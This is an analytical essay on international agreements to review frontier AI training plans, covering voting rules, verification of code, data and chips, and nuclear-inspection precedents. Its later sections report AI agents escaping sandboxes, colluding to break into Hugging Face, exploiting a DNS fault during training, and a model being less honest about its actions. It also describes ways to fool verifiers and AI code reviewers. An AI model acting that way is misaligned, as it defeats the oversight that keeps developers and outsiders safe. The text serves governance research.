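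Under this design, nobody can wrongly block a run or gain by stalling. The risk is that a dangerous run goes ahead unless somebody persuades its developer or its government to stop. States may still find the design attractive because they would give up so little. They would also get a record of declared plans to compare with what happened, and a few years of experience before anyone had to agree on grounds for refusal.

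### Open research and joint limits

The most elaborate recent proposal, *Plan A*, does not use a confidential file. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a scenario of how the world could reach superintelligence safely by 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make AI research public, help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own by doing so.

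*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the supplements, explains how outsiders would see training runs. All training would take place in special research data centres. Companies would still own and operate these centres, but American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that each company logged its activities. The code for the example run would go into a database from which anyone could request material. The weights, some of the data and some of the settings would go into a second database, which no person could read directly. A university group could buy computing time in the same building, test an intermediate checkpoint and publish its concerns before the run ended.

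Under the supplement, the two governments would mainly set rules that apply to many runs. They would agree on which capabilities are too dangerous, when some risk is worth taking, which algorithms to allow, and which lines of research do more for safety than for capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, describes a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Other countries would follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits, and would have a status he calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

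Developers may use a training method until the states agree to ban it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises this idea in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If the governments can't agree, the capability ceiling stays where it is, but a disputed training method remains in use.

The proposal is weakest on how the parties would reach agreement. In the scenario, a training practice becomes forbidden when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is not a decision procedure. Agreements normally narrow what states can bargain over, and the critique gives the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example. It argues that Plan A merely lets the two powers threaten each other with better information.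 Few governments would make their economies vulnerable to a rival without first knowing how they would settle disputes.

Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose. He called the result "relatively structureless" but still much better than the present situation, and invited more specific proposals. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. Radar can show whether missiles are in the air during a nuclear stand-off, but a warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who rarely agree, and each side would suspect the other of using a safety scare as a pretext.

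The critic seems to be right about the procedure, which would be hard to fix. Suppose the United States and China each held 40 per cent of the votes and all other states together held 20. The other states would decide every question on which the two powers disagreed, and each power could expect to lose sometimes. If the two powers held 50 per cent each, neither could be outvoted, but each would have a veto, and the problems of the MIRI draft would return.

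Plan A has a good answer to conflicts of interest. As the transparency supplement points out, under present levels of secrecy the only experts who know enough to advise a government about a company's latest model work for that company. Bringing in rival companies helps, because they will gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but they might also report recklessness that isn't there, and they all share an interest in light regulation. Publication lets people with no stake in the decision check the claims of all the interested parties.

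Full openness also gives away the methods. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness. Its estimate falls to about 47 per cent if auditors and researchers worked behind a security boundary and released only redacted reports, and to about 14 per cent if nobody inside could communicate with the outside. It calls these figures very rough and notes that its members are not security experts. It judges bad regulation to be a greater danger than secret projects using leaked methods. Someone who feared secret projects more would choose the closed version and have to trust the auditors inside.

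### How the rules distribute mistakes

Reviewers can approve a dangerous plan or block a safe one, and the voting rule strongly affects how often each error occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent reviewer approves 20 per cent of dangerous plans and refuses 10 per cent of safe ones. If n such reviewers judge independently and all must approve, they will pass a dangerous plan with probability 0.2ⁿ and block a safe one with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

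| Rule | Dangerous plans approved | Safe plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, always on time | 20% | 10% |
| One reviewer, a quarter of plans unread at the deadline, silence approves | 40% | 7.5% |
| One reviewer, a quarter unread, silence refuses | 15% | 32.5% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 36% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10% | 3% |
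| Two reviewers, both must approve, one also refuses 30% of plans out of rivalry | 3% | 43% |

With these figures, a majority vote of three reviewers approves fewer dangerous plans and blocks fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. Requiring two reviewers to both approve lets through even fewer dangerous plans, but blocks about six times as many safe ones as the majority vote. If rivalry leads one of the two to reject 30 per cent of the plans he would otherwise have approved, the share of safe plans blocked more than doubles, while the share of dangerous plans approved falls by only about one percentage point.

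Whether to require a second signature depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the reviewers receive 250 plans a year, of which five are dangerous. A single reviewer would approve one dangerous plan and block about 25 safe ones a year. Two reviewers who must both approve would let through one dangerous plan every five years and block about 47 safe ones a year. The second signature would therefore prevent 0.8 dangerous runs a year but block 22 more safe ones, so it is justified if one dangerous run does more than about 28 times the harm of blocking a safe one. MIRI's researchers would block far more than 28 safe runs to prevent one dangerous run, but someone who thinks the worst run in this band would produce a somewhat better hacking tool might not.

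The calculation overstates the benefit of the stricter rules because it assumes reviewers make their mistakes independently. American and Chinese specialists read the same research papers and use similar tests, so they would probably miss many of the same dangers. If they made exactly the same mistakes, the second signature would add nothing. Choosing reviewers with different training, or having them look at different evidence, would help more than adding reviewers.

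### Delay as a tactic

A government can usually slow a rival without refusing approval. Under the book's draft, the government's nationals on the technical body's staff could ask for more documents on day 29, then for a further extension to read them. Under the two-signature rule, the government could leave the inspector's post vacant. It could also claim that secret intelligence made a run look dangerous, which nobody else could check, or have its own companies file a hundred trivial plans in the same week. If plans are approved automatically when reviewers don't respond in time, a dangerous plan could also be approved because reviewers had no time to read it.

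A competitor can benefit from delaying a rival's model. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms mentioned in the previous section, a four-month delay lets the competitor match that model with about 30 per cent less computing. By then the delayed developer may have lost its customers or its best engineers.

An agreement could limit this in several ways. It could fix in advance what a complete plan contains, so that the review period starts when the last item arrives and a new request doesn't pause it. It could allow one extension of set length, require written reasons for a refusal, and send appeals to a small panel that includes neither the refusing state nor the applicant. It could also require publication of each government's refusal rate, so that a country that refused 40 per cent of a rival's plans and 5 per cent of its friends' would be under pressure to explain the difference.

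Each of these measures makes a dangerous approval somewhat more likely. A reviewer with a valid concern would run out of time to finish investigating it, and one whose objection relied on secret intelligence would have to expose a source or drop the objection. The default could reasonably vary with the size of the run. A reviewer's silence might count as approval for a run just above 10²² FLOP, where the likely harm is small and there are many plans, and as refusal for one close to 10²⁴ FLOP.

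### The procurement channel of the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set up a similar procedure, called the procurement channel. It let Iran buy certain nuclear and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and nuclear uses) only with prior approval. The exporting company's government, not the company itself, sent a proposal to the UN Security Council, which passed it to a Procurement Working Group of seven states: Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and Iran. A European Union official coordinated the group's work.

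Under the deal's fourth annex, each state had 20 days to approve or reject the proposal, and any of them could ask for 10 more. If nobody had objected by day 30, the group recommended approval. One objection blocked it, but two members could then refer the proposal to the deal's Joint Commission, which had 10 days to decide by consensus. The coordinator had to report the outcome within 35 days, or 45 after a referral. The recommendation then took effect unless the Security Council passed a resolution against it within five working days. The whole process could take about seven weeks, nearly twice as long as the example training run.

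Under this procedure, silence counted as approval, and every member had a veto. It also avoided the main loophole in the book's draft, because a member could extend its time only once, by ten days. The time ran from when the coordinator received a proposal with all the supporting information listed in the annex, including the item, the exporter, the buyer, and the intended use and place of use. A state that wanted to block a purchase had to state its objection openly to the other members. The appeal was weak, though, because the state that had objected also sat on the Joint Commission and could object again.

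The channel handled about 40 proposals in its first three years. The members approved roughly two-thirds of them and rejected a few, and the exporting states withdrew the rest. Governments that disagreed about much else, including the United States, Russia and Iran, could evidently run a system of prior approval with vetoes and short deadlines, which is somewhat encouraging for the AI proposals.

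The reviewers received only forty proposals in three years, about one a month, while a treaty with MIRI's limits might bring in several hundred training plans a year. The approval rate is also hard to interpret, because exporters may have submitted only sales that they expected to pass, and a proposal may be withdrawn because it would have been refused. The UN Secretary-General's reports also described suspected transfers that no state had submitted. A shipment of valves or carbon fibre is easier to judge than a training plan, because the reviewers had an agreed list of sensitive goods, knew what each item could do, and could arrange a later check that the item was where the buyer had promised to put it.

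After the United States left the deal in May 2018, the remaining members could still approve a sale, but an exporter that went ahead risked American sanctions even with the working group's approval. The channel lost its basis in September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran, a step that Russia and China called unlawful. The working group was able to continue without the American vote, but under a rule that requires both an American and a Chinese signature, nobody could approve a run if either country left.

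## What is checked before computing starts

Before a run begins, reviewers can check whether the plan's figures are consistent, whether the code and data comply with the agreement, and whether the chips are where the developer says they are. Judging whether the model would be safe is harder and requires other evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that registering research plans in advance mainly stops people from breaking the rules by accident. Registration also removes an excuse, because if forbidden work goes ahead anyway, either the reviewers misjudged the plan or the developer evaded the review, which is itself a serious violation.

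### What a plan would contain

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a report on each covered run to include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body also approves in advance small changes that the developer may make during the run, which the developer would presumably have to propose. The other items in this table are inferences from what reviewers and later verifiers would need.

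| Item | Status in the draft | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Required | Shows the methods and settings |
| Training data | Required | Shows what the model would learn from |
| FLOP estimate | Required | Places the run in a band |
| Small permitted changes | Approved in advance by the technical body | Separates allowed changes from deviations |
| Architecture | Not listed separately, but the code defines it | Gives the number of parameters |
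| Chips and site | In a separate register, not in the plan | Shows how much computing is possible |
| Schedule | Not mentioned | Gives the chip-hours |
| Data order, random seeds, checkpoint times | Not listed separately | Allows someone to repeat parts of the run |
| Planned post-training | Needs its own report above 10²² FLOP | Affects what the finished model can do |
| Security measures | Not mentioned | Protects the weights from theft |
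| Tests during the run | Not mentioned, but the technical body can request checkpoints | Gives early warning of dangerous abilities |

The most important omission is probably post-training. The draft treats it as a separate training run, so a developer doesn't have to report it if it uses less than 10²² FLOP. For the example model, with 10 billion parameters, that allows about 167 billion tokens of further, unreported training. Reviewers could approve a harmless text predictor without learning that the developer planned to turn it into a hacking tool. A plan that described the intended post-training, however small, would close much of this gap.

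### Do the figures agree?

A reviewer could first calculate the number of parameters from the model's configuration file. Suppose the file for the example run specifies 41 layers with 218 million parameters each, plus 1.05 billion parameters in the tables that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers. The total is 9.99 billion, which agrees with the declared 10 billion. If the file specified 82 layers, the model would have about 19 billion parameters and the run would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the draft's threshold for a ban.

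The training settings should give the same token count as the plan. At 4 million tokens a batch, 3.75 million steps use 15 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula, which leaves out attention, then gives the declared 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Next, the reviewer compares the declared computing with the booked hardware. The plan needs 1,024 H100s for 26 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer has booked them for 60 days, the chips could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilisation, which is more than twice the declared need and above the ban threshold.

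*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and uses it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Reviewers can do a similar calculation before the run starts by subtracting the chip-hours it needs from the chip-hours booked. The 60-day booking comes to 1.47 million chip-hours. The run needs about 630,000, or 725,000 with a generous 15 per cent added for failures and testing. The remaining 750,000 or so would be enough for a second run larger than the first.

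The developer may have an innocent explanation. Cloud companies often rent chips in fixed blocks, and the developer might want to use the remaining weeks to answer customers' questions with an existing model. It could also claim that its code is slow, but the declared run would fill the 60 days only if utilisation averaged 17 per cent. That would be surprisingly low, since Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model, trained on up to 16,000 H100s.

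Reviewers could test the claim by timing a thousand steps. At 40 per cent utilisation this takes ten minutes, and at 17 per cent it takes 23. But the developer could slow the code for the test, so engineers would have to look for the cause of any delay. If they found no good explanation, the technical body could make approval conditional on a shorter booking or on a declared use for the remaining time.

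A 26-day booking would also allow a larger run. If the code used 8-bit numbers, the same chips at the same utilisation could perform 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The reviewer therefore needs to know which number format the code uses.

These checks take an afternoon and would catch honest mistakes and careless lies. A competent cheat could pass them by submitting figures that agree with each other. Those figures would still be useful, because verifiers could later compare them with electricity bills, chip activity and the size of the finished model.

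### Reading and building the code

The developer's own training code might be 30,000 lines long, which one engineer could read in 100 hours at 300 lines an hour. The libraries, compilers and drivers it depends on contain millions of lines, too many to read in time, so reviewers would probably accept published versions and check that the developer's copies match them.

Engineers would follow the text from the storage disks into the model, find the formula that measures prediction errors, and confirm that training would stop after 3.75 million steps. They would also look for ways to change the run from outside. For example, a program that fetched its settings from another computer each morning could pass the review and train a different model the next day.

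Code can also behave differently when someone is checking it. If a verifier later repeats a small part of the example run on eight chips, the program could count the chips and follow the approved procedure only when the number is not 1,024. A careful reader might find an obvious test for the number of chips, but the same behaviour could be spread across several innocent-looking functions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial repetition as an open research problem.

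Even a perfect reading of the source code doesn't show what the chips will run. A compiler first turns the code into machine instructions, and someone could alter the result. In 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems use. The attacker had put the script that activated the back door in the packages for distribution but not in the public source repository, so people who read only the repository would not have seen the script.

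A reproducible build protects against this kind of substitution. The developer fixes the versions of the compiler and libraries and removes variable details such as the time of compilation. Two teams then compile the source independently and should get bit-for-bit identical files. Volunteers have done this for more than 90 per cent of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, so the method is practical for ordinary software.

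Some AI training software generates chip instructions while it runs, after testing which version is fastest on the available hardware. The developer could generate these instructions beforehand and freeze them, though this might slow training. A compromised compiler could also insert the same back door into both teams' files, so the teams should start from compilers with different origins. They would need to do this work on computers that both the developer and the inspectors trusted.

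Scher suggests using AI systems to screen the code. The system would report only findings relevant to the agreement, such as a new training algorithm, and would not reveal the rest of the code to human inspectors. Software companies already use AI reviewers to look for bugs. But a developer trying to hide a violation could add comments or strange code designed to mislead the reviewer. Scher notes that inspectors would need assurance that the system could not be manipulated this way, was not itself sabotaging the review, and had examined the right code every time.

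Inspectors could measure part of this by planting known violations in test programs and counting how many the system found, though this would only test it on tricks they had thought of. Human engineers should probably still read the developer's own 30,000 lines of code, with AI screening as a second check there and as the main check on changes to the libraries.

### The list of permitted techniques

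Scher and colleagues also propose that inspectors compare the code with the list of techniques permitted in covered runs. The definition of a technique covers architectures, optimisers, ways of dividing text into tokens, data selection and generation, training algorithms, and ways of splitting the work among chips. For the example run, inspectors might record a dense transformer, the common AdamW optimiser and next-token prediction, all of which would surely be listed.

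The draft doesn't explain how precisely the list would describe each technique. If an entry read only "AdamW", a developer could add ten lines of code that made training much more efficient and still claim to be using a permitted optimiser. If the entry specified every setting, the developer would need permission to change a learning rate. A workable entry would probably include reference code and a permitted range for each setting, with an expert to rule on anything else.

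Methods are checked at this stage because researchers can invent them on very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors could easily miss experiments of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and training a large model takes many chips. A secret research group would therefore eventually want to use a large cluster. If all large clusters were monitored, inspectors could catch the group when it submitted code containing an unfamiliar method.

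One objection to a permitted list is that it holds back useful research. If a university developed an optimiser that cut training electricity use by a third, or a method that made models refuse dangerous requests more reliably, it could not use either in a covered run until the technical body added it to the list. The United States and China could each veto the addition.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions, better algorithms would defeat the limits on computing. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need so little computing that no limit on chips would contain them. They want the restrictions to be narrow. The agreement would still allow, and would encourage, research on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

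This reply is consistent if the agreement is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable. It works less well for safety research, because the same method often makes a model both safer and more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn text predictors into popular chatbots. A technical body might struggle to decide whether to permit the next such method.

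An agreement meant only to let states know what others are training doesn't need this list. It could require developers to point out new methods in their plans without banning those methods. Inspectors would still have to read the code, but a mistake about whether a method was new would not stop the run.

### Reviewing 15 trillion tokens

A training dataset of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 11 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 375,000 working years to read it, so reviewers would have to combine a list of the files, random samples and automated filters.

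The file list would give each file's source, date, size and token count, and any filtering the developer had applied. Reviewers could check that the counts added up to 15 trillion and that the total size was plausible. At four bytes a token, the prepared data would occupy about 60 terabytes. They could also compare files with public datasets and skip exact copies of those they had already reviewed. But the list gives only the developer's description of each file, so a file labelled as news articles could contain virology papers.

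Reviewers can test whether the labels are accurate by checking a random sample of passages. They should choose the passages by random number after the developer has fixed the file list, so that the developer can't prepare those passages specially. If a fraction p of the tokens is forbidden material, the chance that n random passages contain none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, reviewers need about 3/p passages for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that contains forbidden material.

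| Forbidden share | Tokens | Passages needed | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 750 billion | 59 | 1 hour |
| 0.1% | 15 billion | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.001% | 150 million | 300,000 | 2.5 working years |
| 0.0001% | 15 million | 3 million | 25 working years |

Sampling is good for checking broad proportions. Scher gives the example of a rule that no more than 5 per cent of the training tokens may be computer code, intended to stop developers from building models that can do AI research. If the true share were 5 per cent, a sample of 10,000 passages would usually give an estimate between 4.6 and 5.4 per cent. A sample of that size would almost certainly expose a developer that had used 10 per cent.

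Small quantities are much harder to find, and they can matter. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful behaviour may take more documents. But 250 such documents would make up only about 0.000003% of the example dataset, and reviewers would have to read around 100 million passages to have a good chance of finding one.

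An automated filter can examine all the data. A classifier with 100 million parameters needs about 3 × 10²¹ operations to process 15 trillion tokens, which takes the example's 1,024 chips two hours. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the developer has hidden 1,500 virology papers among 15 billion documents. A filter that caught 90 per cent of the papers and wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would flag 1,350 of the papers along with about 15 million harmless documents.

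A larger model could examine the flagged documents. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand, about 15,000 false alarms would remain, which people could read in 250 hours. This estimate is optimistic, because the two models would tend to misunderstand the same documents. A developer could also translate the papers into an obscure language or encode them in a way that the filters didn't recognise but the new model could learn.

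Reviewing data for quality is harder still. A developer can make a model much more capable by choosing better examples or by having another model write clear explanations, and each passage may look harmless. Scher says that even defining an improvement in data may be difficult in an agreement. An agreement could limit the share of AI-written text, the models that may write it, or the subjects it covers. Detectors of AI-written text make many mistakes, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on the developer's records of where the text came from.

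A review of a training dataset can give good evidence about its main contents but weak evidence about small additions. An agreement that relied on keeping a few thousand dangerous papers out of 15 trillion tokens would need the developer's cooperation or some way to test the model after training.

### The site, its chips and its security

The draft agreement requires states to give the technical body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and to update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type, number and network connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

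Before the example run, inspectors would compare this register with the chips in the building. The 1,024 H100s would normally occupy 128 servers with eight chips each. At five minutes a server, one team could count the chips and read the serial numbers in about 11 hours. If the team found 1,536 chips, the site could perform 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the planned 26 days. The inspectors would then have to find out whether the extra 512 chips belonged to the same cluster or were used for something else.

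Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, if states let them in. They suggest that such access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Inspectors could also check whether the power supply matched the declared equipment. The servers in the example would draw up to about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, so inspectors would question a 10-megawatt supply.

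A security review would focus on who could copy the model. A thief could send the 20 gigabytes of weights over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in less than three minutes. Reviewers could check which employees had access to the weights, how much data could leave the building, and whether an alarm would stop a large transfer. They could also run a test program inside the planned reinforcement learning environment to see whether it could reach the internet. A developer might refuse, with some justification, to give foreign inspectors a detailed map of its defences, but it could let them try particular attacks under supervision instead.

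### Supervised access to secrets

Scher and colleagues try to protect developers by controlling how inspectors see the material. As in the book's draft, staff of the technical body would read the data under supervision, with logged access and safeguards against copying. They can review the code and data at the training site or through another secure method the body has approved. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data away.

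Suppose the example dataset includes two million hospital records. An inspector who opened a random sample might see patients' names and diagnoses, and European data protection law would require a legal basis for this. The developer could remove the names first, but the inspector would then have to trust that it had removed nothing else. It would be better to run an agreed filter over the full records and show inspectors only the passages it flagged. The access log would also need protection, since a note that someone had opened a particular patient's file could itself reveal private information.

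Classified data are a greater problem. An American defence laboratory could not let a Chinese inspector read its documents, even under supervision. Under the draft, the technical body could then refuse the run for lack of access. The draft allows more automated methods and less physical access when monitoring chip use at sensitive sites, but its article on training has no similar exception for reviewing data. Leaving 1 per cent of the example dataset unread would exempt 150 billion tokens from review, enough to hide almost anything. Banning classified material from covered runs would be safer, but some governments would probably refuse to sign an agreement with such a ban.

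Supervision can keep inspectors from copying commercial secrets, but not from remembering a good training recipe. The proportions of web text, books, code and mathematics in a training set might be just ten numbers, and an important improvement to an algorithm might be one line. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Automated review would help, because an inspector who never saw the recipe could not pass it on.

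Two of the draft's rules also conflict. Inspectors must leave all data at the site, but the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering. If a French company sent its code to the technical body, both governments would be entitled to a copy. Keeping the code in France would avoid this, although inspection reports describing the code would still go to both governments. The drafters could limit the obligation to findings about compliance.

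The ban on removing data would also make later checks difficult if the parties read it literally. Inspectors need to keep at least a short fingerprint of each approved file so that they can tell afterwards whether someone changed it. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the contents, but it is still data. The text should expressly allow inspectors to take these fingerprints with them.

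### How the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants

The IAEA's rules on design information are a close precedent for much of this. A state fills in a questionnaire about each nuclear facility, covering its purpose, capacity, location and layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and the methods for tracking that material.

States originally had to provide this information at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, when the building might be nearly complete. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the agency's board moved the deadline forward to the decision to build. States now send preliminary information at that point, a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another describing the plant as built at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

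A similar sequence could work for AI. A developer could give notice when it decides on a run, submit the full plan before reserving the chips, and send the final code and file list shortly before training. The periods would have to be much shorter, since 180 days is about seven times the length of the example run.

Inspectors verify the design by walking through the plant with the drawings. They measure equipment, follow pipes, and pour known volumes of liquid into tanks to check their capacity. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, they used laser scanners to record the pipework in rooms that would later be too radioactive to enter. The agency can return to check for changes throughout a plant's life. A state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, provided it keeps the documents available for later examination. This is much like the rule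 in the draft AI agreement.

Iran's Fordow enrichment plant shows why the deadline matters. In 2007 Iran announced it would return to the older rule, although the IAEA held that a state could not do so on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about Fordow, which it had been building for years. Inspectors visited the following month and found the plant matched the design information Iran had given them, but they still had questions about when and why Iran had started building it.

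A developer can replace its training code in seconds after inspectors leave, whereas inspectors who scan pipes inside a concrete room can expect most of them to be there a year later. Inspectors of an AI run would therefore need to compare the files with the approved versions when training starts and again while it is running.

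## Whether a plan can show that a run will be safe

If the files on the cluster match the approved versions, the developer is training the model it described. Reviewers still have to decide whether that run should go ahead, and they have to decide before anyone can test the model. The argument for giving them this power has three premises:

1. A model can cause serious harm during training, or while its developer tests and uses it internally, before any release.
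2. A review after training may therefore come too late.
3. Reviewers can tell an acceptable plan from a dangerous one in advance.

Events in 2026 made it much more plausible that models can do harm before release, but the evidence that reviewers could identify which training plans are dangerous is far weaker.

### Harm before release

OpenAI has disclosed several cases in which its models got out of a sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them. Two of the clearest cases happened during evaluations, and one happened during training.

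OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the contest rules asked entrants to upload them to GitHub, a public site for computer code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then uploaded its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it.

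In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

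The training incident took place on 20 September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI discloses a model control scare"), a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access, which it used to contact an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

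Of the three incidents, only the Hugging Face break-in did obvious harm to outsiders. The accounts also depend largely on what OpenAI noticed and recorded, so they are no basis for estimating how often such incidents happen. Still, they support the general claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow with capability.

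A treaty that reviewed only training plans would have covered only the September case, because developers can also evaluate a model after training ends. To cover the other two, a plan would have to include the tests and internal uses the developer intended for the model.

All three cases also involved models with tools. During pre-training, the example model only predicts tokens in a fixed dataset and cannot contact anyone. The main danger at that stage is that someone steals the weights. The 2026 incidents are therefore a good reason to review reinforcement learning and testing, but a much weaker reason to review the 26 days of pre-training.

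### When a later review is enough

A review after training can still prevent harm from a model's release. In September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer received it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. The case suggests that a developer can hold back a model it has already paid for, although OpenAI had a good substitute to sell and hopes to reuse the base model.

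A review after training does little to prevent theft or harm during training. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that thieves could take a company's methods before it has built any dangerous model. He also doubts that governments could arrange a joint halt at the last minute. These are good reasons to review a run before it ends, but they don't show that the review must happen before the run begins.

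### Predicting a model from its plan

Engineers use scaling laws, which they fit to the results of smaller runs, to forecast a large run's loss, or average prediction error. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, and N and D mean the same as in the 6ND formula. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset were, because text is not fully predictable. For the example run, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.08, or about 1.94. Developers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e^L, or 6.9 in this case. This means the model is roughly as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones.

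This is a long extrapolation, since Hoffmann and colleagues used far less text per parameter. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted data from the charts in the Hoffmann paper and got different constants, which put the example run's perplexity at about 7.5. A developer can predict loss much more accurately from its own small runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. A run with a ten-thousandth of the example's computing would take its 1,024 chips under four minutes, so reviewers could reasonably ask for a dozen such runs with the plan.

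A reviewer can't tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. Suppose a hacking task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task in 11 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent a step it completes 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 90 per cent. A tester who scored only finished tasks would see a new ability appear suddenly, although the model had improved steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Testers could look for such abilities in advance by measuring the separate steps in small models and extrapolating, but they would first have to think of the task.

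The record of such forecasts is mixed. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, but warned in its report that other abilities remained hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho's review of published results, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39 per cent of the time. Newer models are probably harder to forecast, since much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning and long reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence").

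How a model will behave may be even harder to predict than what it will be able to do. OpenAI had the code and data for GPT-6.1 Astra and had recently built its predecessor, yet it learned only from tests after training that the new model was more deceptive than the old one. Outside reviewers with 30 days to read the training plan would probably not have predicted this either.

Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty relies on the review of plans, don't claim that a plan can show a run will be safe. They write that no one can say with any certainty how an AI would act in situations that differ from its training. They add that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

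Reviewers may not know what to ask for. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that when METR prepared a report on risks at AI companies, it had to link every question to a specific risk in advance and could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". She thinks the science is too young for outsiders to know beforehand which information will matter. A treaty that fixed the contents of a plan would have the same weakness, because its drafters would also have to choose the information in advance.

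Reviewers could still reject some plans with confidence. If a developer proposed to give a skilled hacking model a live internet connection and no monitoring, any competent reviewer should refuse. Plans with no visible mistake are harder to judge. The people planning the September run could have written in good faith that the model would have no internet access, because they didn't know about the faulty network setting.

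### Computing as a stand-in for danger

An agreement could avoid most of these judgements by limiting computing instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that coordination might ideally rest on international approval of a safety case, but they use a limit on pre-training computing because the field's understanding of AI safety is underdeveloped.

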